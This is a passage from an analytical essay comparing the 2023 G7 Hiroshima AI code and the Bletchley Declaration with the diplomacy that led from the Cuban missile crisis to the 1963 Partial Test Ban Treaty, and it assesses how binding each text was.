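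The borrowing broadened the scope of the Hiroshima Process. In May the leaders had listed copyright and disinformation, and the OECD report had kept fairly close to such concerns. By October the code also covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Most of these extreme risks had appeared in the July commitments. The G7 added some of its own, including threats to democratic values and a "chain reaction" that could affect an entire city. The contrast between the G7's focus on generative AI and the British summit's focus on frontier AI was clear in the spring of 2023, but much weaker by the time the texts appeared.

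The drafters also strengthened some items after September and softened others. They extended the item on pre-release safety measures to cover a system's whole life, and added incident reporting to the item on sharing information. But they added the words "where technically feasible" to the watermarking item and "where appropriate" to the one on international standards.

Only one passage in the code resembles a prohibition. Developers "should not" build or deploy advanced systems in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety. The code sets no threshold for substantial risk and appoints nobody to decide when a system has reached it. For states, the code uses "must" only for the duty to respect their existing obligations under human rights law.

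In their statement of 30 October, the G7 (2023) leaders welcomed both texts, called on developers to commit to the code and looked forward to the British summit two days later. The European Commission's *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) describes the code as voluntary, as does the code itself.

### The full framework and Japan's aims

On 1 December the digital ministers met online again and completed the framework. It combined the OECD report, the principles, the code and a set of joint projects, such as work on countering disinformation. The main addition was a version of the principles for everyone involved with AI, including users. All of them were to follow the eleven principles where relevant, along with a twelfth on digital literacy and responsible use. Asia News Network's *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting* (2023) reported guidelines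 for "developers and users".

The G7 ministers also agreed on a work plan for Italy's presidency the following year. They would seek support from other governments, ask more companies to commit to the code and publish a list of those that did. They would also develop a proposal for monitoring tools, a task already announced in the October code.

The leaders endorsed the framework on 6 December, in an online meeting with a crowded agenda. Their G7 (2023) statement opens with long passages on Ukraine and the Middle East, then covers Iran, developing countries' debt and climate change. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the AI passage supports the framework and acknowledges that G7 members' approaches may differ. The leaders seem to have added nothing of substance to what the ministers had finished five days earlier.

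Japan wanted a framework that all seven governments could accept and that would show Japanese leadership. In an article on the process, the Government of Japan explained that the principles and the code use "a certain level of abstraction" so that people with various perspectives could agree on them. In the same article, Yutaka Matsuo, a University of Tokyo professor who chairs the government's AI Strategy Council, placed Japan between countries that promote AI and countries that lean towards regulation. He also praised the speed of the work, which produced the framework in seven months.

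This position suited the G7 in 2023, when the EU was preparing binding rules and the United States had chosen voluntary commitments. In September the ministers had said that each jurisdiction could apply the principles through laws, voluntary commitments or both, so no government had to change its domestic policy to support the text.

The ministers also presented the framework as proof that "democracies can act quickly" in governing new technology. The Japanese government wrote that the code lists actions that developers "must abide by", although the text itself offers "voluntary guidance".

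### Britain's summit and its guests

Rishi Sunak announced the British summit on 7 June 2023, while visiting President Biden in Washington. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* noted that "dozens of leading experts" had warned the week before that AI could endanger humanity, a clear reference to the extinction statement. The British government used the statement to justify the summit, whether or not it had prompted the plan. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in May.

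The announcement mixed concern about safety with national promotion. The government ranked Britain third in the world in AI, behind the United States and China, and said the sector was worth £3.7 billion a year and employed 50,000 people. It claimed that leaving the EU let Britain respond more quickly to a changing market. In the same press release, it welcomed new London offices for OpenAI and Anthropic and announced that Palantir, an American data company, would put its European AI headquarters in Britain. Verdict's *UK to host world summit on AI* reported that Sunak had to answer doubts that the United States would listen to a "mid-sized" country.

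In June the UK government said it aimed to agree on safety measures for assessing and tracking the most serious risks of AI. By 24 August, when it set the date and place, the goal had become less definite. According to the government's *UK to host world first summit on artificial intelligence safety in November* (2023), the talks would "explore and build consensus on rapid, international action". The objectives Britain published on 4 September were, in order, a shared understanding of the risks, a process for future cooperation, measures for individual organisations, joint research, and a demonstration of what safe AI could do for good.

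About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended. Russia was not among the 28 countries represented. Eighteen of them had been on the White House's list of governments it had consulted. The other ten were the United States, China, Indonesia, Ireland, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine.

China was the most important guest from outside the American and G7 talks. In June, Sunak's office had spoken of working with "likeminded allies" and had not mentioned inviting China, but in November China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, spoke at Bletchley. The simplest explanation for the change is that Britain's own ranking put China second, so a summit on the most capable models would have made little sense without it. The British government later gave a more general reason, writing that many participants agreed the risks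 required cooperation beyond "traditional groupings", with those who might have different views and interests.

*AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation* (Sim) reported analysts' hopes that AI could help steady relations between China and the United States. Henshall (2023) considered China's involvement important in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, but saw open questions about its cooperation with the United States.

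The wider guest list at Bletchley probably affected the declaration's wording. The G7 texts repeatedly invoke democracy and democratic values, while the Bletchley Declaration mentions human rights but never uses the words "democracy" or "democratic". It also mentions "codes of conduct" without naming the Hiroshima code, which the G7, a group without China, had welcomed two days earlier. This could have happened without any objection, since British drafters could have predicted what China or Saudi Arabia would refuse.

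### What governments agreed at Bletchley

Governments agreed on the declaration and published it on 1 November, with a day of the summit left. SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) gave its length as about 1,300 words. Twenty-eight countries and the EU could not have negotiated it from scratch in a few hours, so officials must have exchanged drafts beforehand. The British accounts do not describe these negotiations. In UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a minister credited the summit's success to meetings led by ministers and senior officials in the preceding weeks, but he was describing a public dialogue. Britain, as host, probably wrote the first draft.

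The declaration starts with the benefits of AI and its everyday risks, such as bias and threats to privacy. On frontier AI, the governments warn of misuse and "unintended issues of control", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and acknowledge the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This was a notable admission for a text that both the United States and China supported, but it only described the risks and committed no one to a remedy.

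The verbs show how the governments divided beliefs from intentions. This table counts those of which the governments themselves are the subject.

| Verb | Uses | Typical object |
|---|---|---|
| affirm, reaffirm | 6 | A belief, for example that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety |
| resolve | 4 | Continued cooperation, research and dialogue |
| welcome | 3 | Existing international work and help for developing countries |
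| recognise | 2 | The importance of regulation that is "pro-innovation and proportionate" |
| note | 2 | The risk of deceptive content; the relevance of common principles and codes |
| encourage | 1 | Openness by developers and others about how they measure and reduce dangers |

The Bletchley Declaration comes closest to making promises in the four places where it uses "resolve". In the most important, the governments resolve to cooperate further in order to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. "As appropriate" qualifies only "act", so the governments kept discretion over acting on the risks but not over studying them. They wrote "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times and twice reserved the right to follow their own "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They used "must" once, to state that safety "must be considered" at every stage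 of an AI system's life, and did not specify who must consider it.

After agreeing to the declaration, a government had no new legal duty. Politically, other governments could expect it to:

- help identify shared safety risks and build scientific evidence about them
- develop its own risk-based policies, including more openness from companies, methods for testing models and expertise within government
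- support an international network of research on frontier AI safety
- keep taking part in international discussions and continue research
- meet the others again in 2024

Only the last item has a date. A government could reasonably claim to have done the rest by funding some research and sending officials to conferences. Siân John of the security consultancy NCC Group welcomed the declaration but told SiliconANGLE that leaders needed clear, measurable targets. Joseph Thacker, a security researcher at AppOmni, objected that it did not address attacks on AI systems that have access to other software tools, which could be dangerous even when the underlying model is not.

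### What went into the chair's summary

The declaration was already public, so the discussions at Bletchley could not change it. Britain published their results separately on 2 November, in its own name, in the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). A chair's summary needs no line-by-line approval from the guests, so the host can include ideas that only some of them support.

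All the countries present backed an international scientific report on frontier AI led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Only "a number of countries", along with the companies, agreed on government-led testing of new models before release. This plan came closest to the safety measures Britain had promised in June. But the countries committed themselves only "depending on their circumstances", and the companies agreed to support only "appropriate" independent testing of their next models. Britain presented its new AI Safety Institute as a first contribution.

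Seven companies also prepared for the summit by publishing safety policies on 27 October, with the British government's encouragement. The same seven had made the White House commitments in July, so the American talks had in effect supplied the industry side of the summit as well as much of the G7 code.

Participants at Bletchley also raised a set of "more ambitious policies" and put them off to later summits. Several people suggested voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Another proposal was to presume certain models dangerous until their developers proved them safe, which would have created "gates" before release. Others wanted governments to test models early in training, or to limit how often a system could fail. Any of these would have required someone to define a threshold and check whether a company had met it. Participants discussed binding rules, but the agreed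 text did not include them.

The declaration promised a meeting in 2024 without naming a host. In the summary, Britain announced a small virtual summit with South Korea within six months and a full one in France about a year later. Because more meetings were planned, the guests could postpone unfinished proposals and disagree without making the first summit a failure.

British ministers, like the Japanese government, described their result in firmer terms than the text supports. One minister told Parliament that 28 governments had "signed" the declaration and that it "committed" them to further collaboration. He also said that the summit had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety", which had been one of its aims from the beginning.

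### Why the work went quickly

The drafters of the Hiroshima code started with usable text. The shared phrases show that much of it existed by 21 July, and the G7 ministers acknowledged the OECD principles as a foundation. This is the best-documented reason for the drafters' speed, and it fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. The American commitments were much newer than the OECD principles, but leading companies supported them, and the White House had already discussed them with every other G7 government.

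Existing forums helped the G7 more than they helped Britain. The documents show that the G7 had a ministers' meeting in April, a leaders' summit in May and a deadline at the end of the year, when Japan's presidency would finish. On 30 October the leaders told ministers to "accelerate" the remaining work. Britain had no regular meeting to use, so it created its own deadline by announcing an autumn summit and later setting the date, ten weeks ahead. These deadlines probably made officials compromise sooner, though this is an inference.

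The hosts' statements make it equally plain that they wanted a result, but the effect of that wish is harder to judge. Sunak had announced a summit before there was anything to sign, and an open failure would have embarrassed him at home and in Washington. Britain therefore had reason to prefer a text that every guest would accept over a stricter one that China or the United States might reject, though no published document records such a choice.

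General wording clearly helped Japan secure agreement, because the Japanese government said it had used abstraction for that purpose. Britain made no comparable admission. The Bletchley Declaration uses "appropriate" as an escape clause five times and refers to national circumstances, which suggests the same method, but some of that language is routine in diplomatic texts and would probably have appeared even without time pressure.

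Neither text required ratification. The test ban took 66 days to move from signature to entry into force, so a similar step after Bletchley would have delayed the result only until early January 2024. Avoiding a treaty probably saved more time earlier, during drafting. Officials who know that a parliament will vote on their text, and that other states can hold them to it, have to consult lawyers and argue over each definition. The Bletchley governments could define frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the most advanced of the day, a moving standard that would be very hard to apply in a treaty.

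The lack of any checking also made agreement easier, though again the documents show only that there was no checking, not that this helped. The G7's timetable offers some indirect support. In October the governments promised proposals for monitoring whether companies followed the code. By December they had finished the principles, the code and the plan for joint projects, but not the monitoring proposals.

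## From the Cuban crisis to the Partial Test Ban Treaty

The governments at Bletchley agreed quickly on a text, but nobody would check whether they followed it, whereas the nuclear powers spent the four years before the Cuban crisis arguing about how to verify a test ban. By August 1962 the United States and Britain had nevertheless drafted most of the treaty they signed a year later, so the crisis can explain only what changed after that.

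### What existed before October 1962

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests, which put pressure on the United States to do the same. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, arranged with Khrushchev for scientists to meet in Geneva that summer to study how to detect secret tests. The scientists concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They left open who would staff the posts and how an international body would decide whether to send inspectors to a suspicious site.

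The day after the scientists finished their report, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two powers did the same. Political talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958, after all three countries had hurried through some last tests.

The pause in testing held until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Western politicians accused Khrushchev of breaking an agreement. In *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), a letter of 28 September, he replied that there had been no agreement, because nobody had signed anything and each government had stopped by its own decision. He added, correctly, that Eisenhower had declared in December 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing.

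The Geneva talks stalled over underground tests. Instruments record an underground explosion as a tremor, much like a small earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit a share of the unidentified tremors. Eisenhower also hoped inspection would bring "qualified observers" into a closed society, which is roughly what Soviet leaders feared. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

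An American mistake made the problem look worse than it was. In January 1959 Eisenhower's science advisers announced new data suggesting that many more earthquakes than expected would be indistinguishable from explosions. The US Air Force office behind the analysis had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators rightly challenged the figures, but the work was so secret that the Americans took several years to find the error.

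Even so, the three governments came close in the spring of 1960. They agreed in outline to ban all tests except small underground ones, and to observe a moratorium on those. They still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium, and hoped to do so at a summit in Paris that May. Then the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of a final agreement disappeared.

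In January 1959, soon after the talks began, John McCone, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed leaving underground tests out of the ban. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought this politically impossible, because the Soviet Union could then break off the talks and blame the United States. Three months later Eisenhower offered Khrushchev a version of the proposal anyway. Khrushchev refused and held out for a complete ban. Kennedy and Macmillan renewed the offer of a ban on atmospheric tests in September 1961, days after the Soviet Union resumed testing.

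By that November the American government had changed its mind about the offer. *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, includes the minutes of a meeting of senior officials who had just heard how much the Soviet Union had learned from almost fifty tests. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, suggested that the United States should neither repeat the offer without international controls nor accept it from Moscow, and nobody disagreed.

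Nine months later, on 27 August 1962, Kennedy and Macmillan revived the offer, announcing that their negotiators could discuss either a complete ban with inspections or a partial one covering the atmosphere, outer space and the sea. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Rusk had concluded that haggling over the number of inspections was useless when the Soviet negotiators would accept none. By then the Americans had also been conducting their own series of atmospheric tests for four months, which probably made a ban on further ones easier to accept.

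Khrushchev's letter of 28 September, written eighteen days before Kennedy learned of the missiles in Cuba, was partly an answer to this offer. He was willing to sign a treaty covering the three environments if all sides also stopped underground tests while they negotiated about them, and he suggested a limit of five years. If the Americans then resumed underground testing, the Soviet Union would consider itself free to test anywhere. He thought it "impossible" to sign a partial ban while the United States kept testing underground, because the arms race would continue behind a false appearance of agreement.

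Before the crisis, the West had a draft it was willing to sign, and the Soviet leader accepted its main terms on one condition. By July 1963 he had dropped the condition. An explanation of the treaty has to account above all for why he did so.

### The quarrel over inspections

Khrushchev and Kennedy turned to disarmament in the same messages that ended the crisis. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on their letters of 28 October quotes Khrushchev's wish to "continue the exchange of views" on banning nuclear weapons. Kennedy replied the same day that they might make real progress "as we step back from danger". He wanted to give priority to questions about the spread of nuclear weapons and to a test ban.

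On 19 December Khrushchev wrote that, with Cuba settled, the two governments could turn to "a far simpler question", nuclear testing. He offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet soil, after refusing any since late 1961. He believed he was meeting an American offer. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had talked informally with Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, and the Soviet side understood him to say that two to four inspections would be enough.

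In his reply of 28 December, published as *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy wrote that Dean had mentioned only a number between eight and ten. Dean's aide, who was present, confirmed this. Dean and Kuznetsov had spoken without an interpreter. Dean recalled saying that only two of the eight to ten inspections would have to be in areas without regular earthquakes, so Kuznetsov may have thought that two was the total. Khrushchev had made what he saw as a concession, then learned that the Americans wanted four times as many inspections.

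| Date | Yearly inspections the United States asked for | Yearly inspections the Soviet Union would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1961, before the autumn | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 to autumn 1962 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| 15 July 1963 | None, if the ban left out underground tests | None |

Besides the number of inspections, Kennedy and Khrushchev disagreed about where they could take place. Khrushchev wanted inspectors only in earthquake zones, while Kennedy argued that a tremor where earthquakes were rare would be the most suspicious. They also disagreed about unmanned seismic stations, or "black boxes", which Soviet and American scientists had discussed at the Pugwash conference in London that September. Khrushchev had hoped the boxes would make up for having few inspectors. Kennedy's advisers thought that the three Soviet sites were in the wrong places and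 that many more would be needed. On 7 January 1963 Khrushchev agreed to move two of the stations, but he would not raise the number of inspections.

Kennedy tried to keep the discussions going. On 26 January he postponed underground tests in Nevada while the talks continued, but his *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963) ruled out "again accepting an indefinite moratorium". In March the head of the US disarmament agency told the Geneva conference that he regretted any misunderstanding, but that two to four inspections were too few.

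Kennedy was privately prepared to consider six inspections a year, or even five, if the Soviet Union agreed on how they would work. That narrowed the gap to as few as two inspections a year, but a complete ban was still hard to reach because neither leader could easily move further. Khrushchev told the British ambassador that the Western scientists who favoured inspection wanted to bring spies into his country. In April the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, argued that the United States needed to test in all environments to stay ahead, and Kennedy knew that their opposition could defeat a treaty in the Senate.

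### From the June speech to the Senate vote

Kennedy's speech at American University in Washington on 10 June came after months without progress. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and to peace. He also announced the Moscow talks and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. The promise had little immediate effect on American testing, since the last American series had ended in November. His stated aim was still a comprehensive ban. Three days later, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, officials preparing for Moscow put a comprehensive ban first on their list of negotiating subjects and an agreement against spreading nuclear weapons second.

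Burr and Montford credit the speech, together with secret letters between Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev, with breaking the ice. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the speech reports that Khrushchev called it the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. He said this to Averell Harriman on 26 July, the day after the negotiators had initialled the treaty, and the agreement may have made his praise more generous.

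At the opening of the Moscow talks on 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections and agreed to discuss a ban in three environments without inspections. Harriman and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, saw no point in arguing, and the Western draft of August 1962 became the basis of the treaty. The Soviet negotiators objected to a clause allowing explosions for peaceful purposes with the parties' consent and to another letting a party withdraw. On 17 July the Americans gave up the first to keep the second. The Soviet side also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, but in the end did not make the treaty depend on it.

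The treaty bans "any other nuclear explosion" in the three environments as well as weapon tests, because governments could not reliably tell a peaceful explosion from a test without extra controls. It allows underground explosions unless they spread radioactive debris outside the country that carries them out. The treaty has no end date and is open to every state. A majority of the parties can amend it, but the majority must include all three original parties. *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, a State Department narrative, describes how the United States used this rule in 1991 to block an attempt to extend the ban underground.

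The partial ban was easier to defend in Washington than a complete one. Kennedy invited senators to join the delegation at the signing, and the Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty on condition that the government kept testing underground and improved its monitoring of other countries. Rusk and Harriman assured them that the treaty did not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war. In a debate preserved in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Senator William Fulbright called the treaty only a test ban, "not a ban-the-bomb treaty". The physicist Edward Teller and the Republican right attacked it, but the Senate consented by a large majority. By then, American officials were already preparing larger underground tests.

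More than a hundred states had signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty by the day it entered into force, according to a letter from Khrushchev reproduced by HistoryCentral. France and China never signed it. China exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964 and carried out 22 more tests in the atmosphere by 1980, while France carried out 50 in the South Pacific.

### What the crisis added

The argument that the Cuban crisis changed both leaders' priorities relies largely on their own words. In his December letter, Khrushchev linked his new flexibility to the end of the crisis. Kennedy replied that perhaps only those who controlled nuclear weapons fully understood the devastation these weapons would bring. Allison argues that Kennedy's central lesson from the crisis was that nuclear powers must restrain themselves to win restraint from their rivals. On this reading, Kennedy applied this lesson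 in his June promise on atmospheric tests, and the treaty followed from it. Kennedy also warned in his June speech against confrontations that leave an adversary to choose between humiliation and nuclear war, a clear reference to Cuba.

The letters are good evidence that Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted an agreement after October, but it is less clear that they wanted one much more than before. Kennedy had offered nearly the same treaty in August. Khrushchev's inspection offer returned to three, the number he had accepted until late 1961, and he made it believing that the Americans had lowered their demand to the same number. He withdrew the offer seven months later, before the treaty existed, so the concession he most plainly connected with the crisis was not in the final text.

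Kennedy drew other lessons from the crisis. On 22 January 1963 he spoke for forty minutes to the National Security Council and other officials, as summarised in the Office of the Historian's *Notes on Remarks of President Kennedy, January 22* (1963). On Cuba, he stressed the value of giving an opponent time to think, and warned that the United States might have to consider attacking the island again. He strongly emphasised a test ban, but justified it by the danger of a nuclear-armed China. He may have chosen the argument most likely to persuade defence officials. Still, he was speaking privately, less than three months after the crisis, and the notes record no connection between Cuba and the test ban.

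In his address *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy cited Cuba and Berlin as proof of Western resolve. He traced the partial ban itself to proposals from 1959, 1961 and 1962.

Earlier crises had hurt the negotiations. The U-2 affair wrecked the 1960 summit, and the Berlin crisis of 1961 coincided with the end of the moratorium. Both count against a general rule that dangerous moments lead to arms control. The Cuban crisis differed in an important way, because it brought the two countries much closer to war. Burr and Montford, who are more cautious than Allison, write that its dangers made both sides more interested in making progress. They also stress that the two sides still could not agree on a complete ban.

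The crisis probably kept Kennedy and Khrushchev negotiating through a winter in which they might otherwise have given up. Without it, Kennedy would have had less reason to make the June speech and a smaller audience for it. But the two leaders first tried to negotiate a complete ban, and failed. The crisis alone does not explain why Khrushchev then accepted the partial ban on terms he had called impossible in September.

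### Fallout, China and the spread of nuclear weapons

Fear of fallout, the radioactive material that an explosion scatters, best explains what the treaty covers. It bans only the tests that spread debris across borders, and its parties declared that they wanted to end radioactive contamination. Kennedy took the danger seriously. Notes of a meeting in April 1962 record that "everyone but the President" thought radiation in milk was no real problem. The public also had reason to worry, because the United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. A tentative American government study in 2001 estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

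The treaty's coverage is only weak evidence that fear of fallout shaped it, because a wish to avoid inspections would have led to the same terms. The tests that spread the most fallout were also the ones that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Fear of fallout had been strong since the mid-1950s, so it cannot easily explain why agreement came in 1963. The effect of that fear is clearer in domestic politics. In July, before the Moscow talks had begun, Harris (1963) published *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*. Years of campaigning against tests had helped create this support, which then helped Kennedy in the Senate.

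The Soviet quarrel with China fits the timing much better. In July 1963, Khrushchev's government was negotiating with the Americans and the British while also holding talks with a Chinese delegation led by Deng Xiaoping, who attacked Soviet policy. Three days into the test ban negotiations, in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department of State*, Harriman suggested that Khrushchev wanted a treaty at that moment because China would refuse to join. If nearly every other country signed, China would stand alone on a subject that mattered greatly to the poorer countries whose support both communist powers wanted. Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, had told Harriman that "all 130 countries" should join and put pressure on China.

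If the treaty was meant to isolate China, that would explain why a partial ban had become good enough. Such a treaty needed many signatures quickly, but it did not need to stop underground tests. That aim would also explain why Khrushchev cared so much about whether France joined.

However, the evidence comes from only one side, and Harriman called the theory "too nebulous" to guide his tactics. Khrushchev revealed nothing when Harriman raised the subject, and argued that the Chinese would become "more restrained" once they had nuclear weapons. He could have been hiding his motive from an adversary, and Chinese leaders certainly believed that the treaty was aimed at them. But the negotiations also worsened the Sino-Soviet quarrel, so the events of July do not show clearly which caused the other. Soviet records of the decision to drop the underground moratorium would be far better evidence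 than Harriman's guess.

China mattered to Washington for a different reason, which was Kennedy's fear that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. China was the next country he worried about, and had been since before the Cuban crisis. In a 1960 campaign speech, quoted in ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, he suggested that China should join the Geneva talks because Chinese nuclear weapons "could drastically alter the balance of power". He later told Harriman to stress the link between the treaty and the spread of nuclear weapons, and to explore joint action with the Soviet Union against the Chinese programme. Wang (2020), a thesis, argues that the Kennedy administration was using the existing Sino-Soviet split to stifle that programme, more than trying to widen the split.

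The wish to slow proliferation therefore explains why Kennedy kept pressing for a ban, but it explains much less about why the Soviets agreed to one. In Moscow, Khrushchev and his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, dismissed the subject of proliferation so often that Harriman decided not to emphasize it. They did fear a nuclear-armed West Germany. They also disliked an American plan for a NATO nuclear fleet in which West Germans would serve, and Harriman expected them to raise that plan if he pressed them on proliferation.

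A partial ban was also a poor tool against proliferation, since a new nuclear power could still test underground. Some of Kennedy's advisers doubted it would work but "believed it was worth a try". The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks it helped somewhat by making tests much more expensive.

Although the direct evidence is thin, the break with China is the most plausible explanation for Khrushchev's change of mind, because the other possible causes had been present for years. The long argument over inspections also mattered, though less dramatically. In September 1962 Khrushchev could still hope for something better than a partial treaty. By the summer of 1963 both sides had learned that they could not agree on a complete ban, so he was choosing between a partial treaty and none.

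### Castle Bravo and ChatGPT

The American test called Castle Bravo is a more likely source of the demand for a test ban than the Cuban crisis. In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected a force equal to about eight million tons of TNT and got about fifteen million, roughly a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. An American military analysis two months later found that such a bomb could contaminate about 5,000 square miles at levels dangerous to life. Fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and the inhabitants of a nearby atoll. One of the fishermen died, and radiation certainly contributed to his death.

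The Bravo test meets Birkland's criterion of harm more easily than either the Cuban crisis or ChatGPT's release. The harm was physical, had identifiable victims, and showed that more was possible. The test also suggested a remedy, since people who feared fallout could demand an end to testing.

Yet the treaty came nine years and five months later. In May 1954 Eisenhower told his advisers that a moratorium would improve the country's image, since "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", but he did not overrule the Atomic Energy Commission, which denied that testing harmed health. A year later the Soviet Union included an end to testing in its disarmament proposals. The three powers did not stop testing until the end of 1958, and the halt was voluntary.

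In the sequence of events, ChatGPT's release is closer to the Bravo test than to the Cuban crisis. It brought a technology that specialists already knew to the attention of a much wider public, before governments had agreed on what they might limit. The Cuban crisis came after four years of talks on a test ban, when negotiators already had a draft treaty. When ChatGPT was released in November 2022, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, had only begun to discuss a first draft of an AI treaty, and the United States and China had no draft of their own that a shock could revive. Scientists also argued over whether to end nuclear testing, much as AI researchers argued in 2023 about which dangers were real.

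If Bravo is the right comparison, the governments of 2023 look faster than their predecessors. Eleven months after ChatGPT's release, 28 countries and the EU had agreed on the Bletchley Declaration and backed a scientific report on the risks, whereas formal talks on ending tests had not even begun eleven months after Bravo. The declaration was much less demanding than the 1958 moratorium, though, because it did not require anyone to stop doing anything. The moratorium was voluntary, like the Hiroshima code, but it stopped every American, British and Soviet test for almost three years.

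The comparison is also weak on public opinion. Fallout was of no use to anyone outside the weapons programmes, so each new round of tests increased support for the campaign against it. ChatGPT, by contrast, was popular, and people could worry about AI while still using the chatbot every day. Politicians therefore faced a much less definite public demand than they had after the Bravo test.

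## How binding the texts were, and where binding AI rules did appear

The voluntary moratorium of 1958 demanded more of the nuclear powers than the binding treaty of 1963, which let them go on testing underground. How much a text demands is separate from how firmly it binds. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) draws the same distinction, noting that a conference declaration could have exactly the same content as a treaty and still have no legal force. The paper sets aside what a text demands and divides its legal force into three parts.

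### Obligation, precision and delegation

Obligation means that a rule legally binds a state, so that other states can judge its conduct under international law. Precision means that the rule unambiguously defines what it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation means that states have given a third party, such as a court or an agency, authority to interpret the rule, apply it or settle disputes about it.

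Obligation, precision and delegation are each a matter of degree, and each can vary without the others. Obligation is highest for an unconditional duty, followed by duties with escape clauses, language that merely urges, guidelines, and finally texts that expressly deny any intention to bind. Precision is lowest when nobody can tell whether a state has complied. Delegation ranges from courts with binding powers down to pure bargaining. "Hard law" is high on all three, or at least on obligation and delegation, and "soft law" covers the many weaker combinations.

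Vague rules do more damage between states than within them. A national law can forbid reckless driving and leave judges to decide what counts as reckless. Few international rules have a judge to interpret them, so the governments that a vague rule is meant to restrain usually decide for themselves what it means.

The table applies this scale to four texts. Only the scores for the test ban come from Abbott and colleagues, who call it "legally binding and quite precise" but find that it delegates "almost no legal authority".

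| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | High: a flat prohibition, though a party may withdraw if it judges its supreme interests to be at risk | High: it names three environments and covers every nuclear explosion in them | Low: no court, inspectorate or secretariat |
| Bletchley Declaration | Low: governments "resolve" and "encourage" but accept no duty | Low: apart from the meeting in 2024, it offers no way to show that a government has failed to comply | Low: only further meetings |
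| Hiroshima code | Low: voluntary, and addressed to companies rather than states | Low to moderate: it names practices such as outside testing but sets no thresholds | Low: in 2023 nobody monitored or interpreted it |
| Council of Europe AI convention | High for its parties once in force; until then, signatories need only avoid defeating its purpose | Low: general principles that each party carries out in its own way | Low to moderate: a conference of the parties will review how they apply it, but there is no court |

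The test ban scores low on delegation because each party decides for itself whether another has cheated and whether its own interests justify leaving. Abbott and colleagues note that most later arms control agreements copied the withdrawal clause word for word. The clause makes the treaty softer, although its drafters meant it to limit what others might have read as an unlimited right to leave. The rule on underground tests is also less exact than the main prohibition, because it forbids radioactive debris outside the testing country without stating an amount. When American and Soviet underground tests later leaked, each government complained to the other, and no third party could rule on the matter.

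The treaty was therefore binding and more precise than the texts of 2023. The test ban had no international agency, so the lack of one for AI in 2023 cannot explain why governments accepted no binding limit.

The Bletchley Declaration's vagueness also helps to explain why it is not binding. Abbott and colleagues write that, under international law, a significant agreement between states is usually presumed to be binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. Some texts do so openly, such as a 1992 statement on forests with "Non-Legally Binding" in its title. The Bletchley Declaration has no such disclaimer, but a government that resolves to act "as appropriate" has not accepted a duty. According to the US State Department's manual, vague undertakings without criteria for performance are often a sign that the parties did not intend to be bound.

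The Hiroshima code is somewhat more precise. On the scale, it may be closest to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West agreement on security and human rights that was moderately precise and expressly non-binding. But the Final Act set out how governments should behave, whereas most of the code describes what companies should do.

### Why governments choose informal agreements

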